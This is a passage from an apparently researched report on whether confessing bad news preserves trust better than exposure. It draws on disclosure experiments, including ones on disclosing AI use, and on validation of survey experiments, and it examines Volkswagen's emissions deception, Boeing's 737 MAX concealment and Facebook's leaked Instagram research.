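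*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, found that people who disclosed AI use seemed to be departing from normal practice, less committed to their work and less authentic. These are reactions to the use of AI, and the audience would have them however it found out. Comparing disclosure with silence therefore mostly measures how much people dislike the use of AI. A comparison with exposure measures the benefit of volunteering the information, because the audience learns about the AI use either way.

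Long, Oyewole and colleagues found similar evidence for an organisation in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on 1,500 Americans. Participants read four real health messages from the CDC. Some were told at the start that AI had generated the messages, some were told only afterwards, and others read either nothing about AI or a statement that the CDC had not used it. Telling people at the start made the messages less credible, and people remembered 17% less of their content. Telling them afterwards damaged trust in the CDC more and made it seem less transparent.

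Long and colleagues are inconsistent about whether early disclosure also lowered trust in the CDC. They report in their abstract that disclosure preserved the agency's credibility, but in their introduction that disclosure reduced it. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had not used AI for these messages, and nobody contradicted the denial, so even this study did not test what happens when a reassuring lie is exposed.

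The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with 40 news readers in which only detailed statements about AI use lowered trust in the news. Even so, about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed statements.

### Trust in the speaker and acceptance of the product

The vaccine and AI experiments seem to conflict, since disclosure increased trust in health authorities but reduced trust in people who used AI. The most likely explanation is that the health authorities disclosed a fact about a product they recommend but do not make, while the people who used AI disclosed a fact about their own work. A side effect reflects badly on the vaccine, and admitting it reflects well on the authority. When the graphic designer admits using AI, her honesty helps her reputation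 but her use of AI hurts it.

Candour therefore protects trust in the speaker best when the speaker is not responsible for the danger. A manufacturer that discloses a danger in its own product is closer to the designer's position. It can expect to keep more trust than if others expose the danger, but it may still lose some.

The clearest risk of candour is that fewer people will accept the product. Disclosing unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine, even as their trust in the authorities rose. Lower acceptance doesn't always harm the public, since some people should choose a rival product if it is safer, although the manufacturer loses the sale. Admitting uncertainty reduces acceptance less than admitting a defect does, since giving a numerical range did not make people in the British experiment less willing to be vaccinated.

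Candour may also matter most to the people whom reassurance is meant to persuade. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that compared a persuasive message about COVID vaccines with one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. The sample was 2,928 British adults, according to the Communication Initiative. Participants overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccines found it slightly more trustworthy. Health authorities will need those people to listen in the next epidemic, so they have a reason to be candid even if fewer people get vaccinated now. A company that expects to sell one product and then leave the market would benefit much less from the trust that candour preserves.

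## How far scenario experiments predict real crises

Most of the evidence for disclosing first comes from people who read a short text and then rated the organisation or person in it. Some researchers base firm advice on these ratings. Claeys (2017), in *Better safe than sorry*, argues organisations in crisis "should never hesitate to steal thunder". A company that follows this advice assumes customers and investors will react to a real confession much as participants reacted to an invented one.

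### What a vignette leaves out

Researchers usually make participants read the news. In the eye-tracking experiment on the soap company, Claeys told students to read every article on the first screen, so the disclosure group could not miss the company's confession. Many real customers would miss it and hear of the burns only from the consumer organisation, so the experiment overstates the benefit of disclosure for them.

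Vignettes also tend to give every participant the same amount of bad news, whereas in a real crisis, a problem exposed by others may get more coverage than one the company discloses itself. Claeys and colleagues conclude that people pay less attention to criticism after a company has disclosed its own problem. If journalists also lose interest, experiments that fix the amount of coverage understate the benefit of self-disclosure.

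Participants also have nothing at stake. In the experiment on contaminated vegetables, even students who read about an outbreak in their own city rated its importance to them at only 3.67 out of 7. People in real danger would study the facts more closely, and in the mock-juror experiment on processing resources, disclosure did not help with people who were able to do so. Scenario experiments therefore probably make disclosure look more effective than it is, although disclosure's effect on attention to later criticism may be stronger when people feel threatened.

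Claeys dropped nine of the twenty questions on reputation, including whether the company looked like a low-risk investment, because students knew so little about the companies she had invented. A confession strongly influences readers who know almost nothing else about the company. Experiments with invented companies therefore probably overstate the benefit of confessing for well-known companies, especially respected ones, for which Fennis and Stroebe found no detectable benefit. A company with a bad reputation could gain more from confessing than an invented one.

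Most participants answer within minutes of reading the scenario. Even then, some have not noticed who revealed the news, and a year later many more may remember the fault but not who announced it. Immediate ratings therefore probably overstate the lasting benefit of self-disclosure. They may also understate the damage from lying, since in the trust game that damage appeared only after the partner had begun to behave well.

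Finally, most participants report opinions or intentions without having to act on them. *Applicants with a Tarnished Past* describes an experiment in which participants judged job applicants who had done something wrong. Applicants who confessed and accepted responsibility when discovery was unlikely earned more trust than those who blamed others when discovery was imminent, but participants were no more willing to hire them. Experiments that measure only trust may therefore overstate how much disclosure helps sales or an applicant's chances of being hired. Stated intentions can also fail to predict behavior, as they did among airline passengers after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

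### Surveys compared with real votes

To measure such errors, researchers need to compare how people make the same decision in a survey and in real life. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, had a rare chance to do this in Switzerland, where some municipalities held secret ballots until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration.

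In 2014 the researchers recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities and asked each to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics. Some participants saw one applicant at a time and others saw two. The descriptions came either in a paragraph, as in a typical vignette, or in a table. In some versions, participants had to choose between the two applicants. The researchers then compared the effect of each characteristic in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

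In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The table shows how well each survey design reproduced the effects of all the applicants' characteristics. Errors are in percentage points, and the correlation compares predictions from the survey with predictions from the real votes.

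| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not applicable |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not applicable |

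The best design came remarkably close to the real votes. The single-paragraph design, which most disclosure experiments resemble, showed no statistically reliable effect of applicants' origin and so missed the most important fact about the votes. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people who see one applicant at a time pay less attention. Inattentive people may accept every applicant, which reveals no preferences and pushes the measured effects towards zero. In disclosure experiments, inattention would similarly shrink the measured difference between confession and exposure, making disclosure look less useful than it is.

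Even the best design implied that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Experiments may therefore identify what influences people but misjudge how many will act.

Research on corrupt politicians is closer to concealment. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, combined experiments in which voters learned that a politician was corrupt. This information reduced the politician's support by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, but had no effect on average in field experiments, which informed real voters before real elections. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, likewise found no overall evidence that information campaigns changed votes in six coordinated field experiments.

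Disclosure can only reduce a punishment that would otherwise occur. If confessing spares a politician a quarter of the punishment, it saves eight points when the punishment would have been 32 points, and nothing when there would have been none. But the field experiments may understate the punishment. Incerti notes that the messages used in them may have been weak and that some voters may never have received them.

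Surveys predicted too little rejection of immigrants and probably too much rejection of corrupt politicians. In both cases, participants may have given the more respectable answer. Rewarding honesty is also respectable, so scenario experiments could overstate the benefit of disclosure. This risk is smaller when participants read only one version of a story, because they can't tell that the researcher is comparing confession with exposure.

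### Students and missing results

The student sample did worst in the Swiss comparison, showing no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but sizeable penalties for Germans and Austrians. The pooled estimate from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also comes only from students.

*Student Samples in Research* (2024) reviews three concerns that the psychologist David Sears raised in 1986. Students may have less settled opinions than older adults, better-than-average reasoning skills and a greater tendency to comply with authority. Less settled opinions would exaggerate the effect of a confession, and so would compliance if students guessed what the researcher hoped to find. Better reasoning might reduce the effect, if confessing works best on people who do not examine the facts closely.

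The chapter recommends asking whether the process under study would work differently in other people, rather than rejecting student samples outright. Alriyami's experiment on 940 Twitter users suggests that the benefit of disclosure is not limited to students. The size of the benefit may still differ, since Ma and Zhan found that results for crisis responses varied with both the sample and the story.

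The bias from unpublished null results is worst in small studies. With 65 participants split about equally into two groups, as in the AescuMed experiment, a difference in ratings must reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true benefit of disclosure were a quarter of a standard deviation, a study of this size would find a significant benefit only when chance made the measured benefit at least twice as large as the true one. Researchers can reduce the bias by registering their plans in advance and reporting every result, as Dunning and colleagues did.

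### Why real confessions are hard to compare

Comparisons of real organisations avoid the artificial setting of scenario experiments, but organisations choose whether and when to confess. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Peter DeMarzo* describes the finance professor's research on executives who withhold earnings warnings until the market falls, when investors expect bad news and the executives can blame outside events. If a company that confesses at such a time loses less, the reason may be its timing rather than its candour.

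Differences in how serious the faults are can distort the comparison even more. Suppose disclosing first saves any company 2 percentage points of its market value. A minor fault costs 3% after disclosure and 5% after exposure, while a serious fault costs 10% and 12%. If 80% of the companies that disclose have minor faults and 80% of those exposed have serious ones, the average loss is 4.4% for the companies that disclose and 10.6% for those exposed. The gap of 6.2 points is about three times the true benefit of disclosing first.

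Companies might instead confess mainly to serious faults, because those are the hardest to hide. With the proportions reversed, companies that disclose lose 8.6% on average and those exposed lose 6.4%, so disclosure appears harmful. Researchers can adjust for seriousness if they can measure it, but LSE Business Review's *How the media influence investors’ reactions to corporate misconduct* (2018) notes that companies under scrutiny have strong incentives to limit what they reveal.

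Concealment that nobody discovers never enters the data. If 100 companies hide a fault and the 10 that are caught lose 12% each, the average loss from concealment is 1.2%, but a researcher who sees only the 10 scandals would estimate it at 12%.

*Telling your own bad news* (Wigley, 2011) compared news coverage of two pairs of public figures in sex scandals. David Letterman and New York governor David Paterson disclosed their own affairs, while the press exposed the golfer Tiger Woods and Paterson's predecessor, Eliot Spitzer. The men who confessed received fewer stories, and more favourable ones, as the experiments would predict.

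But the scandals differed in other ways. Spitzer had paid for prostitutes, which was illegal, whereas Paterson had admitted to affairs. According to the Pew Research Center, Spitzer's case took up 23% of American national news coverage in one week, almost as much as the presidential campaign (27%). It would probably have been a major story even if he had announced it himself. The Drum's *Lessons in corporate affairs from Tiger Woods and David Letterman* (2010) credits Letterman with controlling the timing and message, but he was also the target of blackmail, which may have earned him sympathy.

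The number of news stories is also an imperfect measure of damage. LSE Business Review reports that investors' reactions to corporate misconduct depended on whether the media gave clear and credible information, not on the amount of coverage.

Zhou and Shin paired similar crises, a sensible way to limit selection bias, and compared the organisations' responses, the framing of messages and the public's emotions. But even if disclosure made no difference, it would come out ahead in at least five of their six pairs about 11% of the time by chance.

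### In defence of artificial experiments

Many psychologists think critics are wrong to expect experiments to resemble real life. Highhouse, in *Designing Experiments That Generalize* (2009), argues that most experiments test whether one thing causes another, which doesn't require that resemblance. No experiment could resemble a typical organisation anyway, since a fast-food restaurant and a multinational have little in common. On this view, an understanding of the cause carries over to new settings even when the experiment looks nothing like them.

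The Swiss comparison partly supports him. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, but responses to the side-by-side table predicted the votes much better. By the same reasoning, an experiment with an invented company can show that people read candour as a sign of honesty, even if no real company resembles the invented one.

But Highhouse accepts that studies that aim to measure the size of an effect need realistic conditions. A company deciding whether to confess needs to know the size, because it must weigh the trust it would keep against lawsuits and lost sales. His defence therefore supports the claim that confession generally preserves more trust than exposure, but it doesn't justify applying the pooled benefit of half a standard deviation to a real company.

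He also criticises experiments that use a single example to represent a whole category, because the result may depend on that example's peculiarities. For example, researchers believed for nearly 20 years that irrelevant information weakens people's predictions about a person, but later experiments found that it usually strengthens them unless the information is highly unusual. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues used only two wrongdoers in six experiments, so testing dozens of crises would be more informative than making one story more realistic.

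### A field experiment that could settle the question

A better test would randomly vary who reveals real bad news and record what people do. EGAP's *Brief 17* describes an experiment in Mexico that is a useful model. Researchers randomly assigned voting precincts to receive a leaflet about corruption in a public fund, a leaflet about the fund that did not mention corruption, or no leaflet. They then examined turnout and votes. The neutral leaflet let them separate the effect of the bad news from the effect of receiving any leaflet.

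A company could do something similar with a minor fault it had already fixed, such as a small billing error. It would randomly divide the affected customers into four groups. One would hear about the error from the company, another would hear about it from an independent consumer body, and a third would receive an unrelated message from the company. The last group would hear nothing until the experiment ended, when the company would tell everyone about the error. Researchers would track cancellations and purchases for a year and record who opened each message.

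If 5% of customers cancelled after hearing from the consumer body and 4% after hearing from the company, the experiment would need about 6,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies would need to take part, with plans registered in advance, to show whether the result held for more than one company and one error.

Such an experiment would measure how much more people trust an organization that confesses than one that is exposed, and how much less they trust it than one whose secret is still hidden. It would not show how often secrets come out. Researchers also could not ethically hide a serious danger or lie about one, so evidence on those cases has to come from real scandals.

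## Consumers and investors after Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen (VW) hid how much its diesel cars polluted, and Boeing kept pilots and a regulator from learning how software on its 737 MAX airliner worked. When the facts came out, buyers, passengers and investors had real money at stake, unlike most participants in scenario experiments. But these groups were not reacting to concealment alone, because both companies also faced large fines and repair bills, and two MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

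### Volkswagen's emissions software

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device". This software made the cars appear to meet emissions limits in laboratory tests, although they polluted more on the road. Volkswagen deceived both the regulators who approved the cars and the people who bought them. The scandal eventually involved about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

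*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studies how American car buyers reacted to Volkswagen's emissions deception. The 2021 revision of the working paper also describes how the deception came out. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that VW diesels emitted more on the road than earlier test results implied. VW voluntarily recalled the cars, but in May 2015 they again failed to match their laboratory results. Regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 diesels, and on 3 September VW privately confessed to them.

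The public learned of the deception on Friday 18 September, when the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused VW. The company admitted it and apologised that Sunday. Over the next two trading days, its US-listed shares fell 33%. The apology did not reassure investors, though the shares might have fallen further without it.

Volkswagen's shares recovered some of the loss by the end of 2015, but in late August 2016 they were still 24% below their price before the scandal. Unlike an abnormal return, this figure also reflects movements in the wider market. Much of the fall probably reflected expected costs. VW set aside more than $18 billion for fines and settlements in 2015 and agreed to a $15 billion civil settlement in the United States in July 2016.

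Posts on Twitter give a more direct measure of public opinion. The share of posts about VW that were negative rose from 3 percentage points below its August average in the two weeks before the news to 26 points above it in the two weeks after. The share that were positive changed less, falling from 3 points above its August average to 8 points below. These data cover only the immediate reaction. Reputation surveys suggest recovery can take much longer, since about half the companies in Matt Tidwell's comparison, which included VW, never regained their earlier scores.

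American buyers also valued VW's cars less in 2016. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the drop in value was equivalent to a price increase of $3,057 per car. Their method values each combination of model and engine type separately, so withdrawing diesels from sale would not by itself produce this drop. Worldwide, however, the group sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker. A growing world market can hide losses in one country, but the scandal did not drive away most of VW's customers.

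### Losses at other German carmakers

Bachmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the scandal also hurt BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes sold in the United States that did not belong to VW. This is hard to tell from sales figures because they combine two opposite effects. Some people may think less of German cars in general and avoid BMW, while others who would have bought a VW may buy a BMW instead.

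The researchers first compared the sales growth of these three makes with that of non-German makes. The two groups had followed similar trends before the scandal, but afterwards growth at the German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. The drop was still 8.4 points without diesel cars, so a general move away from diesel does not explain it.

Switching still affects this gap, because it has three parts:

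gap = effect of reputation damage + sales won from VW − sales won by non-German makes

Someone who gives up on a VW is more likely to choose another German car than a Ford, so switching alone should have made the gap positive. Because the gap was negative, Bachmann and colleagues infer that the other German makes lost reputation, but the gap does not measure how much they lost.

To estimate the amount, they built a model of how households choose cars. The model gives each car a score based on its price, weight, power, fuel economy and country of origin, and on the household's tastes, and the household chooses the car with the highest score. The scores of VW's cars, other German cars and diesels can change separately after the scandal. The researchers also had surveys in which people named the car they had bought and the one they had otherwise "most seriously considered". These answers show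 which cars people treat as substitutes, so the model can predict where VW's lost customers went.

Comparing 2016 with the years 2010 to 2014, they found that the average score of the other German makes had fallen by 0.327. In the model, a price increase of $10,000 lowers a car's score by 1.590 on average. The loss was therefore equivalent to a price increase of

0.327 / 1.590 × $10,000 ≈ $2,057

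Companies that had taken no part in VW's deception thus lost about two-thirds as much value per car as VW did.

Finally, the researchers applied these changes to the 2014 car market, keeping the available models and their prices fixed. The table shows the combined results for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart.

| Cause | Change in annual US sales | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | −244,607 vehicles | −34.6% |
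| Buyers switching from VW | +77,342 vehicles | +11.0% |
| Changed demand for diesel | +1,300 vehicles | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 vehicles | −23.5% |

The 34.6% fall in sales is the model's estimate of what would have happened if the scandal had damaged these makes' reputation but had not led any VW customers to switch to them.

The estimated loss of $2,057 is also uncertain, and by a rough calculation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to $4,200. The model's net loss of 23.5% is also much larger than the 9.2-point gap in sales growth. One possible reason is that the model compares 2016 with a five-year period before the scandal, so its estimate may include the effects of other changes in the car market. Combining the 9.2-point gap with the model's estimate that these makes gained 11% from VW would put the damage to their reputation at around 20% of sales, which is still large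 but smaller than the published estimate.

Bachmann and colleagues consider it unlikely that buyers avoided BMW and Mercedes-Benz because they suspected those companies of cheating too. The West Virginia researchers had also tested a BMW, which passed. Google searches for Volkswagen rose sharply after the news, while searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed at their usual level. The share of positive Twitter posts about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12%, but negative posts did not increase as they had for Volkswagen. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the scandal damaged the shared image of "German engineering", which the carmakers had used in their advertising. However, people can be vaguely suspicious without searching for evidence, so these data do not rule out suspicion of the other carmakers.

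BMW and Mercedes-Benz faced no fines or recalls over VW's deception, so their losses are better evidence than VW's of how discovered deception affects trust, separate from its legal costs. The model estimates that they lost $11.2 billion a year in revenue through damaged reputation, before counting the sales they gained from VW. A company deciding whether to hide something has little reason to consider losses its competitors would bear, so it may be too willing to take the risk.

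### Boeing's flight-control software

Boeing gave the 737 MAX more efficient engines, which it had to mount further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025) explain in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* that this made the aircraft less stable. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could trigger it. Boeing wanted to minimise extra pilot training, and the pilots' handbook did not mention MCAS.

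A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had relied heavily on Boeing's own test flights when it approved the software, was among the last to do so. It did not lift the ban until November 2020. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

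Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, roughly a third of VW's fall over the same length of time. Investors then knew about the crashes but not that Boeing employees had deceived the FAA, so this fall is weak evidence of how they judged the deception. Later that spring, the bank Barclays lowered its rating of Boeing's shares because its survey suggested that passengers would avoid the MAX. NDTV reports that the shares fell by almost 4% that day, but the whole market was falling too.

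Divakaruni and Navarro cite a 2020 estimate that Boeing's fines, compensation and legal fees came to $21 billion, and that its indirect losses from 1,200 cancelled orders were up to $60 billion. The 2021 settlement accounted for just over $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

Some lawsuits against Boeing continued into 2026. Most families have settled, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*, but in May a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of a 24-year-old killed in the Ethiopian crash. In August, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports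 that Ryan's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time. Boeing had accepted liability in 2021, and in return the families gave up their claims to punitive damages, so the awards compensate them for the deaths rather than punish Boeing for concealing the software.

A separate $444.5 million fund covers all 346 victims, an average of about $1.3 million each. The fund comes from a 2025 agreement under which the Justice Department dropped its criminal case against Boeing. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that payments were about to start.

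### What passengers said they would do

While regulators kept the MAX grounded, surveys suggested that many passengers would refuse to fly on it. When the travel research firm Atmosphere surveyed 2,000 US airline passengers in the spring of 2019, only 14% said they would definitely fly on a MAX within six months of its return, according to D'Ambrosio's *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 Max When it Returns*. Nearly half said they would pay $80 more for a round trip on another aircraft. In a Barclays survey of 1,765 fliers, 44% said they would wait a year or more, and only 20% said they would fly on a MAX as soon as regulators allowed it.

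These answers changed only partly over time. *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2020) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll published the day before the MAX resumed flights in the United States. When pollsters told people about the aircraft's safety problems, 57% said they were unlikely to fly on it.

Some experts doubted that passengers would act on these answers. Atmosphere itself did not expect 40% of passengers to avoid the MAX. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said the Barclays figures "mean absolutely nothing", because passengers care more about convenience and price.

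In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, considered arguments for and against expecting passengers to return to the plane. After security officers dragged a bleeding passenger off a United Airlines flight in 2017, 44% of people who knew about it told pollsters they would pay 30% more and make an extra stop to avoid United, but the airline's traffic and profits then rose. Passengers also returned to the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 within six months of a 1979 crash that killed everyone on board.

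However, Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018. US air travel also stayed lower for at least a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barnett thought these cases differed from the MAX because passengers could reasonably fear a repeat, whereas regulators would approve the MAX only once they believed Boeing had fixed it. He predicted that the MAX would soon be flying full.

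### What passengers did

Before the MAX returned, Zhang (2020), one of Barnett's students, tested the surveys against bookings in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, using the seat maps that airlines show to customers. American Airlines planned to use the MAX for five of its twelve daily flights from Miami to New York starting on 18 August 2020. On 1 March, Zhang counted the occupied seats on flights in the two weeks before and after 18 August. On 14 April, when the pandemic had left many flights without bookings, he did the same for an Air Canada route from Calgary to Toronto.

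| Measure | Before the planned switch to the MAX | After the planned switch |
|---|---|---|
| American: average occupied seats on the five flights | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| American: the five flights' share of the route's bookings | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Air Canada: average occupied seats on the affected flights | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Air Canada: the affected flights' share of the route's bookings | 15% | 21% |

None of the differences on the American route was statistically significant, and on the Air Canada route the MAX flights had more bookings. After adjusting for departure time, weekday and price, Zhang found weak evidence that a MAX flight on the American route had 1.7 fewer occupied seats, or about 6% of the average. By a rough calculation, the margin of error extends to a reduction of about 12%, which is still far below the 40% or more of people who said in surveys that they would avoid the aircraft.

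This comparison has limits. People who book a flight five months ahead may not be typical travelers, some may not have noticed the aircraft type, and seat maps miss passengers who have not yet chosen a seat. None of the flights in the study used the MAX, because regulators kept it grounded until November.

Evidence from actual flights supports the same conclusion but is less systematic. Skift (2021) reports that American flew the MAX 14 times in its first week back, and 13 of those flights were more than 90% full. The airline had told passengers which aircraft they would be on and let them switch for free. However, the week included the New Year holiday, and the first day's flights carried many officials and aviation enthusiasts. *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings* (Calder, 2021) reports that the Brazilian airline Gol filled 81% of its seats in the month it brought the MAX back,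 one percentage point less than a year earlier. But that figure includes Gol's older 737s, and people willing to fly during a pandemic may be less worried about danger than most.

Full flights could also hide some avoidance. Barnett points out that if people avoid the MAX, airlines' pricing software will lower fares on MAX flights until the seats sell. On the American route, Zhang found that the five flights were on average $7 cheaper than the others before the planned switch and $10 cheaper after it, so any discount was small. There seems to be no larger study of fares after the MAX returned, as Divakaruni and Navarro's data end in 2019. They found that the grounding left Southwest short of aircraft and raised its fares by 1.7%, or about $4, on routes where it had flown the MAX, so passengers bore part of the cost of Boeing's failure.

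Passengers may have ignored the MAX because few people think about the aircraft when they book. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 39% of adults were familiar with the two crashes, and 3% said that the aircraft model mattered most when they chose a flight. A survey that describes the crashes before asking about the MAX raises a concern that people would seldom have when buying a ticket. *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) reported that by August 2021 most passengers on a MAX did not know what they were flying on, and those who did seemed not to care.

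Passengers also had good reasons to change their minds. In 2019 the aircraft had a fault that Boeing had not yet fixed, but by the end of 2020 regulators in several countries had approved the repairs. Someone could board a MAX because they trusted those regulators, or the pilots, while still distrusting Boeing. Ticket sales therefore show that passengers accepted the aircraft, but not that they had forgiven Boeing.

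### Separating concealment from deaths and fines

Boeing's concealment may have contributed to the deaths. Pilots who knew about MCAS might have recovered control, and a better-informed FAA might have demanded changes. The crashes led to the grounding, compensation and cancelled orders. Most of Boeing's losses could therefore have resulted from the concealment without being a penalty for dishonesty. A company that had made the same mistake honestly would also have had to compensate families and repair its aircraft.

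The most obvious separate penalty for dishonesty is the $243.6 million that Boeing paid for deceiving the FAA, only about 1% of the estimated $21 billion in direct costs. Passengers showed no sign of penalizing Boeing further. They returned to the MAX about as readily as they had to the DC-10, although regulators had grounded the DC-10 for only 37 days. But the evidence on the MAX is too weak to rule out a small effect, and it does not show whether regulators or airlines now trust Boeing less.

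For VW, the deception was the main offence, so the fines were partly a penalty for dishonesty. A smaller case at BMW gives a rough idea of how large that penalty might be. In 2018, German authorities investigated BMW over emissions software in about 11,000 vehicles, and executives said the company had installed the wrong version by mistake. Bachmann and colleagues report that BMW paid $11.6 million, or about $1,050 per vehicle. VW's American and German fines totalled $25 billion, or about $2,300 per vehicle across 11 million vehicles. The difference may reflect VW's deliberate deception, but it may also reflect American law, because none of the BMW vehicles were in the United States.

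### The 2024 door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. Nobody died, but airlines grounded about 170 aircraft. A history of similar crises tends to increase blame, and this accident reminded passengers of Boeing's earlier ones. The travel site Kayak, which lets customers exclude particular aircraft from their searches, said that use of this filter had risen 15-fold, according to 404 Media's *KAYAK Lets Users Filter Out Boeing 737 Max 9 Flights*. Dawn's *Boeing’s blowout forces travellers to check plane model before trips* (2024) reports that several travel companies saw more customers checking the aircraft type.

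The filter had been a minor feature, so even a 15-fold increase may represent a small share of passengers. Most of the travel advisers interviewed in Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max 9 issues not expected to faze flyers for long* expected no lasting effect on demand for air travel. Airlines had more reason to hold Boeing to account, because they lose revenue when their aircraft cannot fly. According to Hetzner (2024), Alaska Airlines estimated that the grounding had cost it at least $150 million and planned to recover the full amount from Boeing.

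## Trust in technology platforms after leaks of internal research

Unlike most MAX passengers, Facebook users know whose product they are using, and many use it every day. The company, which also owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has had two large scandals over things it knew and had not told the public. Both allow a comparison of people's opinions of the company with their behavior.

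### What the 2021 leak revealed

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. In *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) reported that the company had spent three years studying how Instagram affected young users. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. Facebook's researchers also concluded that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on rival apps.

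Facebook had been more reassuring in public. In March 2021, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research he had seen suggested connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health. In May, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August, two senators asked for the company's internal research. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of it, explaining that it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

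Zuckerberg's answer may have been true, but a presentation he received in 2020 had cited the research on harm, so the answer looks like paltering. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, a true but misleading answer reduced trust in a negotiator nearly as much as a lie did. The senators could see that the letter was a refusal, and one of them said it raised questions about what Facebook was hiding.

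Facebook accepted that the documents were genuine. Newton (2021) wrote in *Using research to improve your experience*, published on the day of the story, that Instagram stood by the research but that the *Journal* had picked a limited set of findings and cast them in a negative light. Raychoudhury (2021) then published more of the figures in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. The table shows how teenage girls who reported a particular problem thought Instagram had affected it.

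| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

On every problem in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Raychoudhury also pointed out that "one in three" meant one in three girls who already had body image issues, and that the teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram made up about 1% of the 2,605 surveyed.

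Some outside researchers shared these doubts. Michigan Public (2021) reported that one of the most quoted findings about girls' bodies came from only 150 respondents, and that large peer-reviewed studies of media use and well-being had mostly found little correlation. The main problem with the finding is that the girls were judging for themselves what had made them feel worse, and they may have been wrong. The small sample matters less, because the margin of error with 150 respondents is about 7 percentage points.

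*Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*, in Science News Explores, reports that Facebook's head of safety told senators, "It's not causal research". She was right, but the answers that favoured Instagram aren't causal evidence either. Facebook also wrote in its own notes that the disturbing findings "should not be ignored". The documents are therefore weak evidence that Instagram harms teenage girls, but much stronger evidence that Facebook had reason to worry and kept this from senators who asked.

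### Trust, use and value

Facebook had already lost much of the public's trust three years earlier. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. It had learned in 2015 that the quiz's creator had passed the data to the consultancy, but had not told the users.

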